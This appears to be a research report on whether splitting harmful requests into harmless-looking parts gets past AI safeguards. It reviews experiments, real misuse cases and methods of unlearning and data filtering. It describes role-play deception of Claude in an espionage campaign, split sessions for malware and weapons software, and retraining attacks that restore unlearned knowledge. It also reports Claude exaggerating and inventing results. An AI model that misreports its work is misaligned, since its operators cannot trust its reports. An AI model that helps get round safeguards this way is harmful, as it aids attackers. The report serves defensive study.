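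The biology results are harder to interpret. o3-mini gave more help than GPT-4o, although it is a smaller model built for reasoning and probably holds fewer facts. The difference could mean that reasoning matters more than knowledge, but it could also arise only because o3-mini refuses less often, since it answered far more of the questions when asked directly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the models with their refusal training removed.

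A better experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that one is also trained on a library of beekeeping books. Researchers would then give both copies the same split questions about bees, with the same model dividing the task and combining the answers. Any difference in the result would come from the added knowledge. To see whether the answering or the dividing model's knowledge matters more, they could repeat the experiment with the beekeeping copy dividing the task instead of answering the questions. Nobody has published such a test with a full-sized model, but Liao and colleagues ran something similar with very small ones.

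### Recovering instructions from scattered facts

They took 100 everyday instructions from the how-to website WikiHow and had a language model turn each one into a list of separate facts. They then mixed the facts into ordinary web text and left out the instructions themselves. In an invented example, the text might never explain how to repot a plant, but one sentence would give the right pot size and another would recommend watering the roots first.

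Liao and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch on this text. The models all had three layers and differed only in width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), which ranged from 32 to 512. Wider models had a lower loss on the missing instructions, meaning that they assigned higher probability to the words in them.

That alone proves little, because wider models predict almost any text better. The experiment needs a control, which the paper describes in two different ways. According to the main text, the control was a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training data. A lower loss on the first set would then show only that those instructions were easier to predict. According to the appendix, the researchers trained one group of models on the facts behind the first set and another on the facts behind the second, then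 tested both groups on the first set. This would be a good control, because the two groups would differ only in whether they had read the relevant facts.

If the appendix is correct, adding the relevant facts lowered the loss, and lowered it more in wider models. This would fit the idea that knowledge and size reinforce each other.

However, a lower loss doesn't mean that a model could have written the instruction. The separate facts kept the original quantities, tools and technical terms, so a model that had memorised those phrases would predict them better in the full instruction, even if it hadn't learned how the steps fit together. The experiment tests whether scattered facts help a model predict the whole instruction. It doesn't test whether split requests get past a safeguard, because these models had no refusal training and answered no questions.

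### Inferring facts that the training data leave out

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no document it has read contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example contained that fact. Each distance narrows down where a place can be. A place 16,900 kilometres from Sydney must lie on a particular circle, and further distances show where on the circle it is.

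When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time on average, though it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred, for example to choose a typical food of the city's country. It did much worse when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, so it had probably worked out the locations during training.

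Broad knowledge helps with this task. A model that had never learned where Paris and Sydney are could not have turned the distances into a name. Similarly, a model that knows a subject well might fill a gap that its developer deliberately left in the training data.

General ability seems to help too. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on the results of individual coin tosses and then asked how biased each coin was. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on this task and on the three others where they compared the two. On three of the four, including the coins, GPT-4 was better at stating what the training examples implied but no better at predicting new examples of the same kind. The theorem on composed risk would not capture this difference, because it depends on how closely a model imitates its training data.

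Treutlein and colleagues warn that the two models may differ in design and training as well as size. They also found the ability unreliable, and thought models then were unlikely to show it on dangerous subjects, where the hints would be more complicated and mixed in with irrelevant documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) has since reported that models can also use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later training examples.

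Larger models aren't always better at such inferences, though. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested whether models that learn a fact about some members of a category extend it to the others, for example from robins and sparrows to finches. When Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters were trained on the same new data, the larger ones made such inferences less often and recalled more of the data. OLMo 2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters showed the same trend. Larger models may have more room to store each example separately, and so less need to find the rule behind them.

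Models have also had trouble combining just two facts. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that every model tested was poor at deriving new knowledge from facts learned in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and Korbak (2024) taught models invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. Models that had learned the two facts separately failed when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. Facts a model already knows may therefore be easier to combine with new ones, which would give models that know more an advantage.

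Newer models do better at combining facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly without written reasoning, and 34% of three-step questions. Progress was uneven here as well, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. But people rarely make a model answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing could first note that Tesla died at 86 and then look for element 86, so difficulty combining facts without writing does little to limit what it can work out.

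## Has misuse by split requests been seen in real use?

Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI have both described people who split harmful work into requests that looked harmless, sometimes after the model had refused to help directly. These people mostly used the models for labour, such as writing and running code, and seldom gained knowledge they couldn't have found elsewhere. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies' own investigations, which can't show how common the practice is.

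A real case is evidence about split requests only if the person split the work on purpose and the model would have refused the whole task. It also matters whether the model's knowledge helped more than a web search would have. Unlike experimenters, investigators can't repeat the operation without the model, so they have to estimate how much it helped.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did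 an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The group had built software in which Claude broke each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Unlike in Brown and colleagues' experiments, the safeguarded model also divided the work, so the copies that divided it must have seen more than one task.

Splitting therefore can't fully explain why Claude helped. The operators also lied to it, claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The operators clearly divided the work deliberately, but dividing a large job among several agents is also a normal way to finish it faster. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to any undisguised request from the group.

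The operation's sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### Direct requests refused, parts answered

Two other cases allow a rough comparison between direct and split requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software who used several ChatGPT accounts. The model refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the developer mostly asked for pieces of code that also had legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer then assembled them, but it couldn't see what happened outside ChatGPT. It disabled the accounts and shared its findings with other companies.

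Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a similar case from Iran. Someone used a set of free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking web-development requests and continued it in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts.

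The refusal rate for direct requests is close to what Kothamasu and colleagues measured for most models in their simulated workplace. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the two results can't be compared further.

Anthropic also found four groups developing software for weapons, two in China and one each in Russia and Yemen. It reports that they split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were building. The group in Yemen was working on guided rockets and missiles, and used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, so evidently not all the parts looked harmless, but other requests got through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies,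 but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

### Harmful projects made of ordinary tasks

Some harmful projects hardly need splitting because most of the work is ordinary. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) describes people who applied for remote technology jobs under false identities. Their behaviour resembled schemes linked to North Korea. They used ChatGPT to write CVs that matched job advertisements, complete coding assignments and answer interview questions as they came up. OpenAI banned the accounts but couldn't tell whether any applications had succeeded.

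OpenAI doesn't describe any refusals in this case, or any attempt to hide the purpose by splitting up the work. Honest applicants also ask for help with their CVs, so a safeguard that checks each request separately has little basis for blocking one. A web search could have supplied advice on writing a CV, but it couldn't have completed a coding assignment for someone who lacked the skill.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries. Anthropic notes that the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls, so anyone who read all the requests together could have seen what they were for.

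Sometimes even a complete conversation looks innocent. A company in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The deception required almost no specialist knowledge.

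The explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 is weak evidence of misuse by split requests. The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reports that the local sheriff said there was clear evidence that the suspect, an American soldier, had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

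Neither statement indicates that he split or disguised his questions to avoid a refusal. The warnings suggest that at least some of the questions looked risky and that ChatGPT answered anyway. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a cause for concern.

### Did the model's knowledge add anything?

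OpenAI found no evidence that the Russian-speaking developer had gained any capability that public sources couldn't have provided. The espionage group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting that it had obtained login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

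Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar judgement about AI-assisted attacks in general. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a sharp increase in these attacks since September 2026. They had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

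That judgement isn't specifically about split requests. The agency attributes the lower costs largely to the wide availability of automated hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An attacker whose model has no safeguards doesn't need to split requests.

Attacks can do much more damage even if AI only makes them faster and cheaper. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. A skilled person might have broken into any one of them without help, but would have struggled to attack so many alone. Researchers who measured misuse uplift on single tasks with no time limit could find almost none in a case like this. Anthropic instead considers how AI changes the speed,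 scale and depth of an operation.

Some of Anthropic's cases also involve discoveries that a web search couldn't have supplied. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude in research that found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic still concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, since the ways of exploiting the new flaws were familiar. Claude presumably hadn't memorised flaws that nobody had documented, so these discoveries are better evidence of its ability to analyse and test software than of its store of facts.

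Stored knowledge probably mattered more in biology. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent several weeks consulting Claude about avian influenza. Claude used its knowledge of the scientific literature to help plan the work and interpret results. The research could have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain early or helped someone create one, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm.

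The researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because stricter safeguards blocked such requests on Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help, and thought a more capable model would have given substantially more. Of these cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that harmless-looking answers together give more help when the model is stronger. But that support is only the company's estimate, and a stronger model would have differed in reasoning as well as knowledge.

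Judgements about what AI adds to cyberattacks may also become outdated quickly. On 1 December 2026, a week after its statement about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. This was a test result, whereas the November statement described attacks that had already happened.

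### Why the cases can't show how common splitting is

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish only part of that. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done.

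The resulting bias can make splitting look either rarer or more common than it is. In an invented example, 900 people misuse a model openly and 100 split their requests. The provider catches half of the open cases but only 5% of the split ones, so it detects 450 open cases and 5 split ones. Splitting accounts for 10% of the misuse but about 1% of what the provider detects. If the provider then publishes the ten most interesting cases and includes all five that involved splitting, splitting accounts for half of the published cases.

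The operations that providers found were often conspicuous. The espionage group made thousands of requests, and the Russian-speaking developer's accounts were linked to posts in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. Someone who asked a few questions for a small project would be much harder to notice.

Each provider also sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. The company behind the dating apps did this, using Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for tasks such as creating profile pictures. If someone divides a task among several providers, each may see too little of it to recognise it.

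Providers can't see how people use models that run on their own computers. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would run models locally within a year, and called the companies' reports a "brief window" into misuse. More than a year later, Anthropic was still finding serious misuse of Claude, but some of the people it caught were already using local models too. One had used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban on the account ended Claude's part in the development but didn't affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

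## Can unlearning remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model?

Current unlearning methods can lower a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, but they usually hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A small amount of further training brings most of it back, although some methods published in 2026 resist this much better. Even when a fact has been removed, the model may be able to infer it from other facts it still holds, and a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. Unlearning is most useful when the provider keeps the model on its own computers, where outsiders can't retrain it.

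### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with WMDP in 2024. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and tries to leave the rest alone:

1. The developer collects hazardous texts, called the forget set, and ordinary texts, called the retain set. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on the subjects that WMDP covers, and the retain set came from Wikipedia.
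2. The developer picks a random direction in the space of possible activations.
3. Further training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards that direction, and holds the activations for ordinary text where they were in the original model.

The training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the ordinary text

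Here h is a token's activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is its activation in the original model. The vector u is the random direction, the constant c sets how far to push the activation along u, and α is the weight on the retain loss. Squared double bars mean squared distance.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and c·u were (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (3, 4) would add (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25 to the forget loss, so training would move its activation towards (6, 8). An ordinary token whose activation had drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 3) would add (3 − 1)² = 4 to the retain loss, so training would push it back towards (2, 1). Because the random direction carries no meaning, the later layers get nothing useful from a hazardous token.

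Li and colleagues report that RMU greatly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. An early version of their paper gives figures for a forerunner called CUT. It used the same kind of two-part loss but pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, instead of in a random direction:

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
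| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Guessing would earn 25% on the first three tests. The models' overall score on the general exam fell only slightly, but their scores fell sharply in neighbouring subjects such as introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

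The damage also depends on the model and the settings. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning biology with RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general exam score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

### Hidden or removed?

A model that stops answering a question may have lost the knowledge, or only its usual way of reaching it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model stops producing the answer, and at the second, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker. The third, true forgetting, makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on the material. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting, which they consider the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge.

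It also matters which material the comparison model never saw. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept behind them. If a developer untrains one beekeeping manual, the model may still know beekeeping from the other manuals. Untraining is enough for an author who wants a book taken out of the training data. Removing dangerous knowledge requires unlearning, as would removing everything the model knows about bees. The method then has to generalise from the texts the developer has to every other text on the subject, including texts the developer may be unable to list.

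Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the correct answers from the model's activations. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that CUT had done more than mask the knowledge. Later tests used a stronger check, training the model again.

### Relearning

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after further training. A good test has to rule out the possibility that this training simply taught the model the same facts again. Xiao and colleagues follow a design from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). The researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. One set consists of the dates of twentieth-century events. Learning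 the date of the first Moon landing doesn't tell anyone when the Berlin Wall fell, so if retraining on some dates brings back others, the model must still have held them.

According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the leading methods of the time. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2025) also found that determined attempts could recover knowledge after unlearning.

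In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences, most of them forms of unlearning, on versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They retrained each version at up to five speeds until it scored above 60% on WMDP biology. All ten defences failed, and at the fastest speed even the most resistant model passed 60% after about 126 training steps. The RMU model started at 26% and needed only 23 to 40 steps at four of the five speeds. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, needed 10 to 30 steps at the same speeds, so RMU added about a dozen steps to an attacker's retraining.

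This test is harder to interpret than the one with dates. The original model started at 48%, so part of the rise to 60% was new learning, and a model that had truly forgotten the subject might also have improved. But it would be very unlikely to have caught up so quickly.

### Methods that resist retraining

Rosati and colleagues also proposed their own defence, SpecDef, which did stop ordinary retraining. It rewrites some of the model's parameters so that the output stays the same but a training step of normal size ruins the model. When the defence was strong enough, every attempt at retraining made the model collapse, usually within about ten steps, while its scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point. Because SpecDef affects harmful and harmless training alike, it would also stop people from adapting the model for legitimate purposes. The researchers also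 proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, though the work required grows in proportion to the size of the model. The same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

Xiao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May, asked why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which reflect features that many texts share, and only a little along the rest. Existing methods mostly change the activations along the few dominant directions. Retraining on related text reverses those changes almost completely, often by more than 90%. The researchers derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses:

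share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−a × v × T)

Here v is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, the same amount of retraining reverses only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, a hundred times as much retraining would reverse 90% along the second direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably reverse these changes, but both results rest on a simplified model of training.

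Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall on the others. It worked best in combination with two earlier techniques. These are the scores on the questions held back from retraining:

| Subject | Original | After RMU | RMU, then retraining | After combined method | Combined method, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
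| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining restored 62% to 90% of the accuracy lost to RMU, but only 9% to 18% of the accuracy lost to the combined method. The combined method also kept the general exam score within about a point of the original. Much of the added resistance to retraining came from the earlier techniques. On cybersecurity, they alone held the score after retraining to 37.2%, and adding the new method lowered it by another 5.6 points.

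In November, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) reported similar resistance from a different approach in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Training improves a model by following the slope of its loss. Their method, BECON, flattens that slope around the released model for the targeted material, so that each retraining step achieves little. They added it to NPO, a common unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable. With NPO alone, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the retraining data. With BECON added, it stayed at 26%. BECON reduced relearning but did not stop it. After retraining on 60 examples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added.

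Longer training may weaken the protection. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by BECON on harmful instructions. It gave harmful replies to 1% of malicious prompts after 5 passes, 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50 passes. They say the method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The protected model also lost about four points on each of two tests of science and common sense.

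Whether unlearning survives retraining depends on the method and on how much effort the attacker puts in. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit that effort.

### Deducing a deleted fact

Suppose an unlearning method really did erase a fact. The model might still hold other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family:

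- Camila's husband is Xavier. (retained)
- Wyatt's father is Xavier. (retained)
- Camila's child is Wyatt. (deleted)

Anyone who gets the first two facts from the model can work out the third. The conclusion is probably right, though Wyatt could be Camila's stepson. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the retained facts using a given set of rules, in any number of steps.

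To achieve this, a method has to block every way of deducing the fact. If the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the method must delete that fact, the target and either one of the two facts about Xavier. There are therefore two smallest sets of deletions, each with three facts. Wu and colleagues measure a method's recall, the share of such a set that it deletes, using whichever set it comes closest to completing. They also measure its accuracy, the share of all the other facts that it leaves in place. A method that deleted the target and the fact about Wyatt's mother would have a recall of two thirds, but the target would be as easy to deduce as before from the two facts about Xavier.

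Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models that had learned 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. A set of 48 rules linked the relationships, so some could be deduced from others. The methods could delete a single target fact with little damage. When the target also had to be impossible to deduce, they either left enough facts to deduce it or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

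The methods worked better on larger models, perhaps because they represent the connections between facts more fully. But every model in this experiment learned facts about the same family. A model trained on broader data will usually contain more facts that someone could use to deduce the deleted one, so broader knowledge could still make deep unlearning harder.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a more selective approach that traces a target fact back to the facts that support it and removes some of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the supporting facts are. In a family tree, the model would lose other details about the same few people, but in biology it might lose material found in standard undergraduate textbooks.

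### Questions that need several steps

Deleted facts can also show up in answers to indirect questions. If a model has unlearned who runs Tesla, it shouldn't be able to say where Tesla's chief executive was born. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after using NPO to unlearn several hundred facts, with some training to preserve other knowledge. They could extract answers to 99.2% of direct questions before unlearning and 66.8% after. For questions that needed a deleted fact as one of several steps, the share fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

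One proposed remedy splits a question into parts, has the original model answer each part, and replies "I don't know" if the unlearned model's uncertainty about any of those answers is too high. This filters the output of a model that still has all its knowledge, so it returns to withholding dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broader test of six unlearning methods on three models, using six patterns of reasoning. The questions concerned harmless subjects such as people's nationalities and the Harry Potter books. The researchers took questions that a model had apparently unlearned, applied one of three recovery methods and counted how many the model could then answer. In 40 of 54 comparisons, it could answer a larger share of the questions that needed several steps than of the direct ones, though many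 of the differences were small. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, one recovery method restored 59% of the direct answers and 76% of the multi-step ones, while another restored between 59% and 60% of both.

These rates were measured after a recovery attempt, so they don't show that indirect questions get more information from an unlearned model in ordinary use. In tests without recovery, the effect of unlearning depended heavily on the kind of reasoning a question required. One method cut a model's accuracy by 64% on questions that required following a chain of facts, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from something false. Qian and colleagues think unlearning mainly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves its connections to other facts intact.

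They also found no method that removed knowledge thoroughly, made it hard to recover and left the model useful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most thorough method removed 93% of the targeted knowledge but halved the model's performance on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99% of that performance but removed the knowledge poorly.

A method called NEDS handles indirect questions better than NPO. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) use it to train a model to suppress a target fact while keeping its answers about closely related facts the same. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B failed every question that needed the deleted fact as one of several steps, compared with 41% after NPO. On unrelated facts about the same subjects, the model answered 70% of questions correctly after NEDS and 94% after NPO. The original model had answered 73% correctly, so NEDS lowered accuracy by only about three points,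 while NPO somehow raised it.

NEDS protects neighbouring facts, so it can't prevent someone from deducing the deleted fact from them. To stop someone from identifying Wyatt from facts about Camila's family, a developer would have to delete some of the facts that NEDS is designed to keep.

### Unlearning behind an interface

Most users of commercial models can only send messages and read the replies. Unlearning may keep dangerous knowledge from these users more reliably than refusal training does, even if they use a jailbreak. Li and colleagues applied an automated jailbreak to Yi-34B and got the correct answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The version treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tested only one question on each of two subjects.

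Unlearning can also suppress dangerous knowledge that the public test questions don't cover. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish. CUT was not trained on these or on the public questions. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning, so CUT had also suppressed the more dangerous knowledge covered by the removed questions. The same experts wrote both sets, so this result applies to closely related questions, not to everything a malicious user might ask.

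Unlearning could also help against split requests if one of the harmless-looking questions depends on a specialised fact that the model can't use.

Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and reserving the full one for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This would reduce the harm to legitimate work. If customers can fine-tune the model, the provider could apply unlearning again afterwards. Checking the model after any update would be sensible, because Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

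Limiting users to an interface doesn't stop every attempt to recover unlearned knowledge. Two of the three recovery methods that Qian and colleagues tested leave the model's parameters unchanged. Shankar and colleagues judge that merely suppressing an answer is enough against casual users but not against someone who searches systematically for a way around it.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

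Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning wouldn't be enough, because language models can use information in the prompt without further training. Suppose a developer removes every trace of a card game from a model. A user can then paste the rules into the prompt and ask for advice on a hand, and the model may play about as well as it did before. The researchers call this "ununlearning" and conclude that providers would still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

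The argument shows that a model can use knowledge it lacks if the user supplies it. But the user has to recognise what is missing and find it elsewhere. That may be the hardest part of the task for a novice, who would still have to do it after unlearning. An expert who already has the facts may want the model only for its reasoning, which unlearning is designed to preserve. A model that can search the web might find the missing material itself, in which case the provider would have to control what the model reads as well as what it retains from training.

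The same objection applies to data filtering, since a model that never learned something can also read about it in a prompt.

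## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data work better?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better if the aim is to keep it out of the model even when someone retrains it. Data filtering removes chosen material before training, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of recovering knowledge it already holds. This takes far more training than undoing most forms of unlearning, although by one estimate, reversing a well-known example of filtering would still cost less than $100. Filtering helps less when an attacker splits a dangerous request into parts, because the parts may ask for ordinary facts that no developer would want to remove.

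### Two filters for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from the same text with most of the material related to biological weapons removed. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and questions with answers.

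The first stage of filtering flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The second uses a classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. The weak filter also skips the classifier for pre-training but uses it for the final mixture, where 4.96% of documents were removed. The filtered models were trained twice on some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

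Running both filtering stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the computing power needed for training, but the filtering was imprecise. On a labelled test set, the keyword list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Many of the mistakes involved COVID-19. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report on oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

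### What the filtered models didn't know

WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than they should be. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped those 405 and kept the other 868. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together. Instead, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

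| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 harder questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

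When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the 868 questions, they still did somewhat better than guessing. After a correction for lucky guesses, the strong filter reduced the share of answers the model knew from about 24% to 14%. Training on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models both by two points, so the filtered models' results weren't just due to unfamiliarity with the format.

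General ability hardly changed. The average over the last four tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Each column gives the scores of a single model, and the seven-point difference on LAMBADA suggests how much a score can vary for reasons unrelated to biology.

However, even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it could answer half of the public WMDP biology questions, while recent open-weight models answer around 80%. A filter for a model that strong would have to keep out much more knowledge.

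### Retraining a filtered model

The researchers retrained the models on scientific papers of the kind the filter had removed, to test how long they would lack that knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. At the fastest training speed, the defences that Rosati and colleagues tested failed far sooner, though on a different model and by a different standard.

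Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's activations for hazardous text.

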